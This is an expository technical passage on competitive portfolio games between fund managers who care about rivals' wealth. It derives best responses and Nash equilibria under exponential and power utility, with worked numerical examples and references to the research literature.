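When rivals hold constant amounts, the manager's best response is also constant, even though the manager is free to choose a policy that changes with time, wealth or the rivals' wealth. This is why it makes sense to look for constant equilibria.

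If ν = 0 and every manager trades the same stock, s becomes σp and the formula reduces to the earlier one, δμ/σ² + θp. If there is no common noise, σ = 0 and the best response is the Merton portfolio, however strongly the manager cares about the rivals. Caring about them still lowers the manager's score, but the manager cannot avoid this by choosing a different portfolio.

In an intermediate case, the volatility of 0.2 consists of common noise of 0.16 and own noise of 0.12. The total variance is still 0.04, so manager 2's Merton portfolio remains 2.5. If each rival holds 4 in a similar stock of its own, then s = 0.64 and the best response is 3.78, compared with 4.5 in a common market. The adjustment for the rivals falls from 2 to 1.28, in proportion to the correlation of 0.64 between any two of the stocks.

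If one rival instead holds 8 and the other nothing, their average exposure s is unchanged, and so is manager 2's best response. But the rivals' own noise averages out less, so the equivalent sure gain falls from 0.0101 to 0.0029. Both figures are far below the 0.0625 of the common market. The rivals' own noise and expected gains thus affect how well off the manager is but not what the manager should hold. The manager's stock cannot offset that noise. The expected gains shift the score by an amount the manager cannot change, and under exponential utility this does not alter the manager's appetite for risk.

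### The rivals' wealth as a debt

A manager who maximises the utility of X − θA is in the same position as an investor without rivals who owes somebody θA on the final date. Lacker and Zariphopoulou give this reading, and Souganidis and Zariphopoulou build their solution method on it. In the language of options, the manager is the writer of a claim, meaning the party that has sold a contract and must pay out on it. Writers hedge what they owe and then invest for themselves, and the best response has the same two parts:

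π = δμ/(ν² + σ²) + θσs/(ν² + σ²).

The first is the Merton portfolio. The second is the covariance between the debt and the manager's stock, divided by the variance of the stock. This is the slope from a regression of changes in the debt on the stock's returns. The regression fits perfectly in a common market and only partly with separate stocks.

The reading also explains why a specialist loses less by ignoring the rivals. In the example with a correlation of 0.64, the hedge is 1.28, and a specialist who leaves it out loses 0.04 × 1.28²/4, or about 0.016 a year, instead of 0.04. A specialist suffers more from the comparison with rivals than a manager in a common market does, but has less to gain from responding to them.

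Anthropelos and colleagues offer two versions of this idea for the ratio criterion. In one, the manager invests in an imaginary market that contains both stocks, but must hold −θ times the rival's allocation in the rival's stock. In the other, the manager invests only in the stock he or she specializes in, but receives a random stream of income that this stock cannot fully hedge. Economists have long studied the second problem for investors with uncertain wages, and it rarely has an explicit solution. The best-response equation of Anthropelos and colleagues presents the same difficulty, and they solve it explicitly only for power and log utility.

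With exponential utility, the difficulty does not arise when positions are constant, but it does when rivals' positions vary at random. Suppose a specialist rival buys more stock whenever the market falls. A fall then increases the amount of the rival's own noise that will later be added to the manager's debt, and the manager should hedge against that now. To do so, the manager needs to know how the rival will behave, so the objection about advance knowledge applies here.

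For such cases, Espinosa and Touzi used a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE), which starts from a known random final value and works back to the present. The final value is θ times the rivals' average gain under their fixed portfolios. Solving the equation gives a process Z that measures how sensitive the remaining problem is to each market shock. The best response then satisfies

σπ = P(Z + δμ/σ),

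where P is a projection that discards any exposure the manager is not allowed to take. In a common market without restrictions, Z is simply θ times the rivals' average exposure, and the formula reduces to the Merton portfolio plus θp. Fu and Zhou (2021), in *Mean Field Portfolio Games*, obtain a similar expression for power utility when drifts and volatilities are random. The fraction of wealth in stock is δ(μ + νZ + σZ⁰)/(ν² + σ²), with separate sensitivities Z to the manager's own noise and Z⁰ to common noise.

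### What stays fixed when the manager changes policy

So far a "fixed" policy has mostly meant a constant amount. The meaning is less clear for a rival who normally holds 4 million in stock but switches to 8 million whenever manager 1 is more than 10 million ahead. A bolder policy by manager 1 would produce such a lead more often, so the rival would switch more often. Would the rival's policy still count as fixed?

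In an open-loop game, the rival does not switch more often. The rival's policy is a random process that gives the rival's position on each date for each possible history of market shocks, and manager 1 takes that process as given when comparing alternatives. In a closed-loop game, the policy is a rule that sets the rival's position as a function of everyone's current wealth. The rule stays the same, but the rival's positions change when manager 1's wealth does.

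*Closed-Loop Nash Competition for Liquidity* (Micheli, Muhle-Karbe and Neuman, 2021) mentions a still more demanding concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the rivals' rules must be optimal even after somebody has departed from the equilibrium. It is the furthest from a best response to arbitrary rivals because it requires rivals to be rational even in situations that should never arise.

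With a common stock and exponential utility, the best response is the same in open and closed loop. Manager 1 can choose the net position π − θp freely, whatever rule produces p, and so adds θ times the rivals' current average to the Merton portfolio. This argument requires that the rivals' rules depend on wealth and not directly on manager 1's current position. With separate stocks, manager 1 cannot cancel the extra risk after the rival switches to 8 million, and so has a reason to consider the switch in advance.

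Constant policies are the same under both readings, because a rival who always holds 4 million does not react to anything. Micheli and colleagues make this point about the explicit equilibria of Lacker and Zariphopoulou and of Lacker and Soret, in which the controls are deterministic. For random drifts and volatilities, Fu and Zhou argue that a closed-loop equilibrium may not exist, but that if it does, it must coincide with the open-loop one. They support this with a short remark, not a full proof.

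Elsewhere, open-loop and closed-loop equilibria usually differ. *Closed-Loop Nash Competition for Liquidity* studies identical traders who act on the same signal about future returns and whose orders move the price against all of them. In the open-loop equilibrium, each trader ignores the costs it imposes on the others, and all of them trade too much. They trade somewhat less in the closed-loop equilibrium, but for realistic parameters it is still much closer to the open-loop equilibrium than to the outcome a central planner would choose. Micheli and colleagues conclude that the simpler open-loop model is a good approximation in their setting.

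The gap between open-loop and closed-loop equilibria often shrinks as the number of players grows. *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk* (2013) models lending between N banks. Its equations for the two equilibria differ only in one factor, which is 1 − 1/N in the open-loop case and 1 − 1/N² in the closed-loop case. With three banks the factors are 0.67 and 0.89, with ten they are 0.90 and 0.99, and both tend to 1 as N grows.

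Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games*, bound the gap between closed-loop and open-loop equilibria in N-player games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They start from a reference game whose costs contain no products of different players' states, where the two equilibria produce the same behaviour. If the actual costs differ from the reference costs by at most ε, the mean-square gap between the two equilibria is at most a constant times N³ε².

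That result is of limited help for fund managers. Even in a quadratic game, ε falls only like 1/√N when each player is compared with the plain average of the others, and the bound then grows with N. Portfolio games also fall outside Cohen and Jian's model, because a manager's position multiplies the noise, whereas players in that model control only the drift.

Rules that depend on wealth can also make the two numbers x and a insufficient to describe the state. In *Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance*, Du, Liang and Wu (2026) let each investor's consumption rise linearly with the investor's own wealth, but require the slope to be the same for everybody. The rivals' total consumption then depends only on their average wealth, so a manager can still work with x and a. If the slopes differed, the manager would have to track every rival's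 wealth separately.

In the model of Du and colleagues, investors do not know the drift and volatility and prepare for the worst case within given ranges. That worst case can depend on everyone's strategies, so one investor's deviation could change it. When Du and colleagues test whether an investor would gain by deviating, they keep the worst-case parameters fixed along with the rivals' policies.

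### Common errors

It is an error to let the rivals' positions change during the optimisation. The error is easy to make when the managers are identical, because they will all end up with the same position. Suppose all three managers have δ = 2 and θ = 0.5. In a common market, replacing the rivals' position by π before maximising turns the score into (1 − θ)X, apart from a constant, and gives π = 2.5/0.5 = 5. This happens to be right, since the best response to rivals who hold 5 is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Espinosa and Touzi used this shortcut for this case in their 2010 talk.

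The shortcut fails with separate stocks. Suppose common noise is 0.16 and own noise is 0.12, as before. If all three managers hold π, each one's score has a yearly mean of 0.025π and a variance of 0.0226π², and the shortcut's maximum is at π = 2.21. But the best response to rivals who hold 2.21 is 3.21. The shortcut finds the best position for three managers who have agreed to hold the same position, but each of them would gain by breaking that agreement.

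Another error is to call a best response an equilibrium. When all three managers in the small market start from their Merton amounts, their best responses are 2.81, 3.75 and 4.69. If all three switch at once, the average of manager 1's rivals rises from 3.125 to 4.22, and manager 1's best response rises from 2.81 to 3.36. The other two also want to buy more, so the new positions are not an equilibrium either.

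Confusing the two versions of the average also distorts the best response. Putting manager 2's δ = 2 and θ = 0.5 unconverted into the formula for the all-inclusive average gives a best response of 3 + 0.4p instead of 2.5 + 0.5p. That is 3 instead of 2.5 when rivals are in cash, and 1.4 instead of 0.5 when they are short by 4. Rivals who average 4 would be a poor test of the formula because the errors in the intercept and slope nearly cancel, giving 4.6 instead of 4.5.

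## Solving for the equilibrium with exponential utility

If the three managers in the small market start from their Merton amounts, each one's purchases give the other two a reason to buy more. In an equilibrium, no manager wants to change their position given the positions of the others. With exponential utility and a common stock, the market has exactly one equilibrium, which can be found in a few lines of algebra.

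### The averaging step

Write Mᵢ for manager i's Merton portfolio and Π for the total that all n managers hold. The others then hold (Π − πᵢ)/(n − 1) on average. Each manager's best response is the Merton portfolio plus θ times that average, so in equilibrium

πᵢ = Mᵢ + θ(Π − πᵢ)/(n − 1)

for all managers at once. These are n linear equations in n unknowns. They are easy to solve by hand because the rivals enter each equation only through the single number Π. Collecting the πᵢ terms gives

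πᵢ = (Mᵢ + θΠ/(n − 1)) / (1 + θ/(n − 1)).

Adding this up over all managers leaves one equation for Π, and its solution goes back into the formula for each πᵢ.

In the small market the Merton amounts are 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75, with n = 3 and θ = 0.5. The formula becomes

πᵢ = 0.8Mᵢ + 0.2Π.

The Merton amounts add up to 7.5, so summing gives Π = 6 + 0.6Π and hence Π = 15. Manager 1 therefore holds 0.8 × 1.25 + 3 = 4, and the other two hold 5 and 6. Each of these positions agrees with the best-response formula:

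| Manager | Merton portfolio | Average of the others | θ times that average | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 5.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 6 |

Competition doubles the total from 7.5 to 15, but not evenly. Manager 1's position more than triples, while manager 3's grows by 60%. The most cautious manager adds the most stock because he or she has the boldest rivals.

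When all the weights are equal, there is an even quicker way to the total. The averages of the others, added up over all managers, come to Π, so summing the best responses gives Π = ΣMᵢ + θΠ, or

Π = ΣMᵢ/(1 − θ).

The number of managers does not appear in this formula. The weight matters a great deal:

| θ | Manager 1 | Manager 2 | Manager 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
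| 0.25 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 4.44 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 9.09 | 10 | 10.91 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 24.14 | 25 | 25.86 | 75 |

At θ = 0.9 the three managers hold almost the same amount, although their risk tolerances still differ by a factor of three.

### Repeated best responses

In the model the managers do not reach these positions by trial and error, but letting them adjust in rounds shows where the extra stock comes from. In each round, all three managers switch to their best responses to the previous round's positions:

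| Round | Manager 1 | Manager 2 | Manager 3 | Total | Distance from 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (Merton) | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 2.81 | 3.75 | 4.69 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 4.38 | 5.39 | 13.13 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 4.69 | 5.68 | 14.06 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 4.84 | 5.84 | 14.53 | 0.47 |

The distance from the equilibrium total halves every round, because each purchase makes the others buy half as much again between them. The total is the geometric series

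7.5 × (1 + θ + θ² + θ³ + …),

whose sum is 7.5/(1 − θ). The first term is what the managers want for themselves, the second is their reaction to that, the third is their reaction to the reaction, and so on.

The process ends at the same point wherever it starts, but a larger weight θ makes it take longer. Removing 99% of the initial distance takes seven rounds at θ = 0.5 and 44 at θ = 0.9. If the managers take turns, so that each one sees the moves made earlier in the round, the total reaches 12.44 after the first round instead of 11.25.

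### The general formula

In *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, Lacker and Zariphopoulou apply the averaging step to managers with different tolerances, weights and stocks. This is Theorem 3 of the 2017 preprint and Theorem 2.3 of the journal version. The average in it includes the manager. Each stock has drift μᵢ > 0, own-noise volatility νᵢ and common-noise volatility σᵢ. Let

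Dᵢ = σᵢ² + νᵢ²(1 − θᵢ/n),

φ = average of δₖμₖσₖ/Dₖ,  ψ = average of θₖσₖ²/Dₖ,

with both averages taken over all n managers. If ψ < 1, there is exactly one constant equilibrium, and in it manager i holds

πᵢ = δᵢμᵢ/Dᵢ + (θᵢσᵢ/Dᵢ) · φ/(1 − ψ).

If ψ = 1, there is no constant equilibrium.

The ratio φ/(1 − ψ) replaces Π. It equals the average of σₖπₖ, the managers' average exposure to common noise. With separate stocks, a manager can respond to nothing else about the rivals, so this exposure is the quantity to solve for first.

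If all managers trade one stock, νᵢ = 0 and the result shrinks to a corollary:

πᵢ = (δᵢ + θᵢ δ̄/(1 − θ̄)) μ/σ²,

where δ̄ and θ̄ are the averages of the tolerances and weights, and θ̄ must be below 1. The small market needs the converted parameters here, a weight of 0.6 and tolerances of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. Then δ̄ = 1.6 and δ̄/(1 − θ̄) = 4, and manager 1 holds (0.8 + 2.4) × 1.25 = 4, as before.

Using the unconverted values, 0.5 with tolerances of 1, 2 and 3, gives 3.75, 5 and 6.25 instead. These also add up to 15, so checking the total won't reveal the mistake.

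### The two parts of the position

The equilibrium position is the Merton portfolio plus an amount due to competition, which is never negative under exponential utility. Manager 1's position is 2.75, more than twice the Merton amount.

With a single stock, the whole position is also a Merton portfolio with a higher risk tolerance, as Lacker and Zariphopoulou point out. The bracket in the corollary is this effective risk tolerance, which depends on the manager's own tolerance and weight and on the averages of both. Dividing the positions by μ/σ² = 1.25 gives 3.2, 4 and 4.8 for managers whose true tolerances are 1, 2 and 3. Someone who saw only the holdings and applied the Merton formula would infer a tolerance of 3.2 for manager 1, which is higher than manager 3's true tolerance of 3.

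Each manager's effective tolerance depends on the others'. Suppose manager 3's true tolerance rises from 3 to 4, which adds 1.25 to that manager's Merton amount. The new equilibrium amounts are 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5, so the total rises by 2.5. Half of this increase comes directly from manager 3's higher tolerance, and the other half from the three managers' reactions to each other.

If all three managers have the same weight, the more risk-tolerant managers still hold more stock. With different weights, a more risk-tolerant manager can hold less. For example, if managers 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they hold 5.38, 4.91 and 4.26, in the reverse order of their risk tolerances. The abstract of *Relative performance concerns among investment managers* reports this possibility as a surprising result, along with conditions that rule it out. Holdings are therefore a poor guide to a manager's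 attitude to risk, even for ranking managers.

In a common market the managers lose nothing by competing, because each manager's net position is still the Merton amount. No agreement among the three could raise anyone's equivalent sure gain. But competition changes the risk in the funds' own wealth, which matters to the clients.

The larger positions also worsen a known weakness of exponential utility, which allows wealth to fall below zero. Suppose fund 1 starts the year with 1 million and manager 1's tolerance is also 1 million. The probability of ending the year in debt is about one in 100,000 with the Merton amount and about one in 15 with the equilibrium amount. Lacker and Zariphopoulou point out that wealth can become arbitrarily negative even without competition, and the remedies they mention restrict the admissible policies.

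### When no equilibrium exists

Suppose all three managers care only about the gap, so that every weight is 1. Manager 1 now wants to hold 1.25 more than the average of the others, manager 2 wants to hold 2.5 more, and manager 3 wants 3.75 more. They cannot all succeed, because the differences between each position and the average of the others always add up to zero. In the algebra, summing the best responses gives

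Π = 7.5 + Π,

which has no solution. Repeated best responses take the total from 7.5 to 15, 22.5, 30 and so on without end.

The positive drift is essential here. If the stock had no drift, every Merton amount would be zero and the equation would reduce to Π = Π. Any position would then be an equilibrium if all three managers held it.

One manager with a weight below 1 is enough to restore the equilibrium. Lacker and Zariphopoulou state this condition as an average weight below 1, and Espinosa and Touzi, in their 2010 talk, state it as a product of the weights below 1. The two are equivalent because each weight lies between 0 and 1.

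The case of two managers shows why a product is natural. Their best responses are π₁ = M₁ + θ₁π₂ and π₂ = M₂ + θ₂π₁, and substituting one into the other gives

π₁ = (M₁ + θ₁M₂)/(1 − θ₁θ₂).

If manager 1 buys one more unit, manager 2 buys θ₂ more, and manager 1 responds by buying another θ₁θ₂. Successive responses shrink to zero if θ₁θ₂ is below 1.

The condition guarantees an equilibrium but not a sensible one. Espinosa and Touzi work out a case in which N managers have the same risk tolerance, N − 1 of them have weight 1, and the last has a smaller weight θ. That manager holds

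M(1 + θ(N − 1))/(1 − θ),

where M is everybody's Merton amount. For M = 2.5 and θ = 0.5 the positions are:

| Managers in all | The manager with weight 0.5 | Each rival with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 27.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 252.5 | 500 |

The position grows without bound as the number of rivals rises. If all 100 managers had weight 0.5, each would hold 5.

This happens because each rival wants a lead of M over the average of all the others. The rivals cannot all lead one another, so the one manager with a smaller weight must hold a position far enough below theirs to give each of them that lead. The required gap is (N − 1)M, or 247.5 for 100 managers. That manager follows the rivals' huge positions halfway, which raises their positions further. Only a weight of exactly zero protects the manager. The slide describes the result as the impact of surrounding "stupidity".

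The figure of 252.5 depends on unlimited borrowing and on a stock price that does not react to these purchases, so it should not be read as a forecast. But the example shows that a manager's own moderation does little to protect them if nearly everybody else cares only about the gap.

### Separate stocks

Suppose now that each manager trades a separate stock, and that these stocks all have the same drift and the same two volatilities ν and σ. Any two stocks then have the correlation σ²/(ν² + σ²), and the best response becomes

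πᵢ = Mᵢ + θ × correlation × (average position of the others).

This is the common-market equation with a smaller weight, so the averaging step works as before. With ν = 0.12, σ = 0.16 and θ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.64 and the weight effectively falls from 0.5 to 0.32. The managers' total holding is 7.5/(1 − 0.32) = 11.03, and the three individual holdings are 2.60, 3.68 and 4.75.

In their talk, Espinosa and Touzi give the result for identical managers in the limit of a large group. Each holds the Merton amount times

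1/(1 − θρ²).

In their notation ρ² is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.64 means ρ² = 0.64. With θ = 0.5, the factor is 1.47 at that correlation and 1.14 at 0.25. If each stock's drift and volatility stay fixed, the best-response equation gives the same factor for identical managers in a group of any size.

If there is no common noise, the correlation is zero and competition changes nobody's portfolio. The formula of Lacker and Zariphopoulou seems to disagree. With σᵢ = 0 it gives

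πᵢ = δᵢμᵢ/(νᵢ²(1 − θᵢ/n)),

which for three managers with a weight of 0.5 is 20% above δᵢμᵢ/νᵢ². The 20% has nothing to do with the rivals' behaviour. It comes from including the manager in the average, and converting δ and θ removes it exactly.

If any stock has own noise, an equilibrium exists even when every manager has θ = 1, because the quantity ψ in the theorem reaches 1 only if every weight is 1 and no stock has own noise. In the example with a correlation of 0.64, three managers who care only about the gap hold 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78 times their Merton amounts on average. Espinosa and Touzi give a similar condition for managers who have the same weight and can each trade only certain combinations of stocks. An equilibrium exists if the weight is below 1 or if no investment is open to all of them.

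Another of their examples lies between a common market and full specialisation. There are as many independent stocks as managers, and each manager may trade every stock except one. Identical managers then hold

M/(1 − θ + θ/(N − 1))

in each stock open to them. With two managers the factor on M is 1, since they have no stock in common. With three managers and θ = 0.5 it is 1.33, and with ten it is 1.8. Here the rivals' average holding of a stock is lower than that of the managers who trade it, because one of the rivals is not allowed to buy it.

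For three identical managers with θ = 0.5, the examples compare as follows:

| What each manager may trade | Position as a multiple of Merton |
|---|---|
| One common stock | 2 |
| Own stock, correlation 0.64 | 1.47 |
| Two of three independent stocks | 1.33 |
| Own stock, correlation 0.25 | 1.14 |
| Own stock, no correlation | 1 |

Fu, Su and Zhou (2020), in *Mean Field Exponential Utility Game*, let each manager hold two stocks, one driven only by the manager's own noise and the other only by common noise. This separates the two motives. The position in the own-noise stock is of Merton type, and only the position in the common-noise stock responds to the rivals. If each of the three managers could also buy their own independent stock with drift 0.05 and volatility 0.2, they would hold 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75 in it, and would still hold 4, 5 and 6 in the common stock.

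*N-player and mean field games among fund managers considering excess logarithmic returns* (2025) also has a public and a private stock for each manager, and a unique constant equilibrium. However, it applies exponential utility to excess log returns rather than to money. The exponential of a logarithm is a power, so the model belongs with those that use power utility and wealth ratios. Without the public stock, it is mathematically the same as Lacker and Zariphopoulou's power utility model.

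### Specialists would gain from an agreement

Specialists, unlike managers in a common market, do lose by competing. Take three identical managers with δ = 2 and θ = 0.5, whose stocks have a correlation of 0.64. In equilibrium each holds 3.68. The equivalent sure gain in relative wealth depends on what they all hold:

| Position of each manager | Equivalent sure gain per year |
|---|---|
| 2.21 (best agreement) | 0.0277 |
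| 2.5 (Merton) | 0.0272 |
| 3.68 (equilibrium) | 0.0155 |

All three managers would be better off if they ignored one another and held the Merton amount, but each would then gain by buying more.

Each specialist buys more stock to match rivals' exposure to the common noise, which also increases the specialist's exposure to idiosyncratic noise. This idiosyncratic noise then enters the rivals' benchmarks, and they cannot hedge it. This does not happen in a common market, where there is no idiosyncratic noise.

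### Consumption makes the positions change over time

The equilibrium positions are constant because the managers' appetite for risk, measured in money, is the same on every date. This changes in the model of Du and colleagues, in which investors with exponential utility also consume along the way. The equations still close through averages of the investors' positions. For given drifts and volatilities, however, the Merton part of the best response is now

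1 + κ(T − t)

times as large, where T is the final date and the constant κ governs how much investors consume out of their wealth. Early in the period an investor can spread a loss over many later dates, so a given loss hurts less.

The coefficient on the rivals' positions stays the same throughout. Since the system is linear, multiplying every Merton amount by a factor multiplies every equilibrium position by the same factor. With κ = 1 and a one-year horizon, the three managers in the small market would start with positions of 8, 10 and 12 and reduce them steadily to 4, 5 and 6.

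### Is it the only equilibrium?

Lacker and Zariphopoulou proved that no other constant equilibrium exists. They left open whether there are other equilibria in which positions depend on wealth. Deviations from the constant equilibrium need not be constant themselves, so a manager at 4, 5 or 6 has nothing to gain from any admissible policy, including one that changes every day.

For a common stock, there are no other equilibria. The best-response formula holds however rivals' positions vary, so in any equilibrium the managers' positions satisfy the same three equations on every date and in every scenario. The only solution is 4, 5 and 6. This agrees with a theorem in the 2015 paper by Espinosa and Touzi. According to Fu and Zhou, that theorem gives a unique equilibrium for general utility functions when managers face no trading limits.

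This argument fails with separate stocks because the best response to a rival whose position changes also depends on what that rival will do later. Espinosa and Touzi obtained a unique equilibrium for exponential utility when managers face trading limits and the market's coefficients are not random. But they called it a deterministic equilibrium, and Fu and Zhou say that their own uniqueness result adds random strategies, among other things.

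That result is for power utility. When drifts and volatilities are constant, Fu and Zhou show that the constant equilibrium is the only one among bounded policies, those that keep the fraction of wealth in stock within a fixed limit. Lacker and Zariphopoulou assumed from the start that rivals' policies were constant, so they could not detect other kinds of equilibrium. Fu and Zhou prove that, under a technical condition, every equilibrium must solve a system of equations in which a BSDE runs backward in time and the managers' wealth runs forward, and that this system has only one bounded solution.

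Fu (2022), in *Mean Field Portfolio Games with Consumption*, uses the same method to show that the equilibrium Lacker and Soret found in their model, where investors also consume, is again the only one among bounded policies. The proof covers the game with infinitely many investors.

The answer is probably the same for exponential utility and separate stocks, but neither paper writes out the proof. Fu and Zhou state the system of equations for a very large population, say one can solve it "in exactly the same manner", and offer the analysis on request. Fu describes the approach as general enough to include exponential utility.

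Bounded policies are also a narrower class under exponential utility than under power utility, because a policy is an amount of money rather than a fraction of wealth. A manager who always keeps 10% of current wealth in stock has a constant policy in the power model but an unbounded one in the exponential model, since wealth can grow without limit. A uniqueness theorem for bounded policies would therefore not rule out an equilibrium in which managers follow even this simple rule.

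## Solving for the equilibrium when managers compare wealth ratios

Suppose the three managers in the small market have power utility and judge themselves by X/G^θ, where G is the geometric mean of the other two managers' final wealth. The method for finding an equilibrium hardly changes, but the result does:

| Manager | Risk tolerance δ | Merton portfolio | Equilibrium, exponential utility | Equilibrium, power utility |
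|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 6 | 2.32 |
| Total | | 7.5 | 15 | 5.18 |

The exponential positions are amounts of money and the power positions are multiples of each fund's own wealth, so each column can be compared with the Merton portfolio but not with the other column. Competition doubles the sum of the positions under exponential utility and cuts it by almost a third under power utility, where manager 1 ignores the rivals.

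### The steps that change

The manager again needs two numbers, own wealth x and the rivals' geometric mean g. If each rival keeps a constant fraction πₖ of wealth in stock, g moves like the price of a single stock whose sensitivity to the common noise is s, the average of πₖσₖ over the rivals. The guess for the highest expected utility is now

V(t, x, g) = f(t) U(x/g^θ), with f(T) = 1.

Because π is a fraction, it appears multiplied by x everywhere, and the first-order condition becomes

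π = −(μxVₓ + σs·xgVₓg) / ((ν² + σ²)x²Vₓₓ).

Every term again contains V, which cancels and leaves the best response

π = (δμ + θ(1 − δ)σs) / (ν² + σ²).

The only difference from the exponential formula is the factor 1 − δ on the rivals' term. For log utility the guess needs a separate form, but the answer is the same formula with δ = 1. In a common market it reduces to

π = δμ/σ² + θ(1 − δ)p,

where p is the average fraction that the rivals hold in stock.

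With θ = 0.5, the three managers' best responses are

π₁ = 1.25,

π₂ = 2.5 − 0.25(π₁ + π₃),

π₃ = 3.75 − 0.5(π₁ + π₂).

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives 0.875π₂ = 1.406, so manager 2 holds 1.61 and manager 3 holds 2.32.

If the managers start from their Merton portfolios and adjust in rounds, the total goes from 7.5 to 4.38, then 5.47, 5.08 and 5.21. It overshoots each time because managers 2 and 3 cut their holdings when the others hold more, without knowing that everybody else is cutting too. Under exponential utility, the total climbed steadily instead.

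### Why log utility is the dividing line

A gamble that doubles or halves a manager's score with equal probability leaves the average logarithm of the score unchanged, so a log investor is indifferent to it. A manager with a tolerance below 1 rejects it, and one with a tolerance above 1 accepts it. Both are risk averse in the usual sense, but the first dislikes spread in the logarithm of the score and the second likes it.

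This matters because a ratio turns into a difference on that scale. In a common market, the part of the score's equivalent sure growth rate that the manager can influence is

πμ − π²σ²/2 + ½(1 − 1/δ)σ²(π − θp)².

The first two terms are the expected growth of the manager's log wealth, which the rivals do not affect. The last term contains the variance of the log score, which depends on how far π is from θp. When δ is below 1, the coefficient of this variance is negative, so the manager is penalised for distance from θp and raises π towards the rivals' holdings. When δ is above 1, the coefficient is positive and the manager benefits from distance. If the rivals are invested in stock, the manager then gains more distance per unit of lost growth by holding less stock than by holding more.

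The effect can be large enough that managers with very different δ end up with identical portfolios. If the rivals hold 2.5 times their wealth in stock and θ is 0.5, a manager with δ = 0.5 raises the stock holding from 0.625 to 1.25 times wealth, and a manager with δ = 3 cuts it from 3.75 to 1.25.

### The general result

Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2019) solved the game for managers with different tolerances, weights and stocks. The result is Theorem 14 of the 2017 preprint, and the geometric mean in it includes the manager. Let

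Dᵢ = σᵢ² + νᵢ²(1 + (δᵢ − 1)θᵢ/n),

φ = average of δₖμₖσₖ/Dₖ,  ψ = average of θₖ(δₖ − 1)σₖ²/Dₖ.

There is exactly one constant equilibrium, and in it manager i holds the fraction

πᵢ = δᵢμᵢ/Dᵢ − (θᵢ(δᵢ − 1)σᵢ/Dᵢ) · φ/(1 + ψ).

Corollary 15 covers the single stock, where the position is

πᵢ = (δᵢ − θᵢ(δᵢ − 1) δ̄/(1 + ψ)) μ/σ²,

with δ̄ the average tolerance and ψ now simply the average of θₖ(δₖ − 1).

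The exponential theorem required ψ < 1, which failed when everybody in a common market cared only about the gap. No such condition is needed here. With a single stock, each manager responds to the population's average position with slope θᵢ(1 − δᵢ), which is always below 1 because θᵢ is at most 1 and δᵢ is positive. The managers' responses to one another therefore can't push their positions up without limit, and the denominator 1 + ψ stays positive. It also stays positive with separate stocks, because own noise only weakens the responses of managers with a tolerance below 1.

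These formulas reproduce the small market's values of 1.25, 1.61 and 2.32 once its parameters are converted to a weight of 0.6 and tolerances of 1, 2.67 and 6.

The guarantee of an equilibrium depends on counting the manager in the mean. With the average of the others, an equilibrium may fail to exist if somebody's tolerance exceeds the conversion limit, 1 + (n − 1)/θ. Take two managers who share the small market's stock, with θ = 0.5 and tolerances of 2 and 5. Their best responses are

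π₁ = 2.5 − 0.5π₂ and π₂ = 6.25 − 2π₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives π₁ = π₁ − 0.625, which has no solution. If both managers have a tolerance of 3 instead, each wants to hold 3.75 minus the other's position, so any two positions that add up to 3.75 are an equilibrium.

### Half cautious, half bold

In a population where half the managers have δ = 0.5 and half have δ = 2.5, the average tolerance is 1.5. All of them trade one stock, have the same weight θ, and compare themselves with the mean that includes everybody. Corollary 15 then simplifies to an effective risk tolerance of

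1 + (1 − θ)(δ − 1)/(1 − θ + θδ̄),

which takes the place of δ in the Merton formula. Competition moves every tolerance towards 1 by the same proportion:

| θ | Effective tolerance, δ = 0.5 | Effective tolerance, δ = 2.5 | Stock held by the cautious | Stock held by the bold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.52 | 1.34 |
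| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

As θ rises from 0 to 1, the cautious half nearly doubles its stock holding and the bold half cuts its holding by 60%. The average holding falls here only because the average risk tolerance is above 1, and it would rise if the average tolerance were below 1.

At θ = 1, every manager holds the log investor's portfolio. If a manager's rivals all hold it, the ratio of any other fund's wealth to theirs has an expected value of at most 1. A manager who also holds it gets a ratio of 1 for certain, and no risk-averse manager would exchange that for an uncertain ratio with no higher mean. This is true for any degree of risk aversion, so managers who differ only in risk tolerance hold the same portfolio.

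With the same tolerances and weight of 0.8, the exponential model gives effective tolerances of 6.5 and 8.5. The modeller's pairing of utility and criterion therefore determines whether strong competition makes managers reckless or makes them all alike.

### When the bolder manager holds less stock

In the table above, the bold managers never hold less than the cautious ones. With unequal weights they can. Suppose that nearly everybody in a large group has a tolerance of 3 and ignores rivals, so the average position is 3.75. A few managers do care, with θ = 0.8. Their best response is

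1.25δ + 0.8(1 − δ) × 3.75 = 3 − 1.75δ.

In this small group, a manager with δ = 0.5 has a stock position of 2.13, a log investor has 1.25, and a manager with δ = 2 sells the stock short, with a position of −0.5.

More risk tolerance has two effects on a competitive manager. It raises the Merton portfolio by μ/σ² per unit of δ, and it lowers the response to the rivals by θp. The second effect is larger if θp exceeds 1.25, the log investor's position. In *Many-player games of optimal consumption and investment under relative performance criteria*, Lacker and Soret express this as a critical competition weight,

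θ_crit = (1 + average of θₖ(δₖ − 1)) / δ̄,

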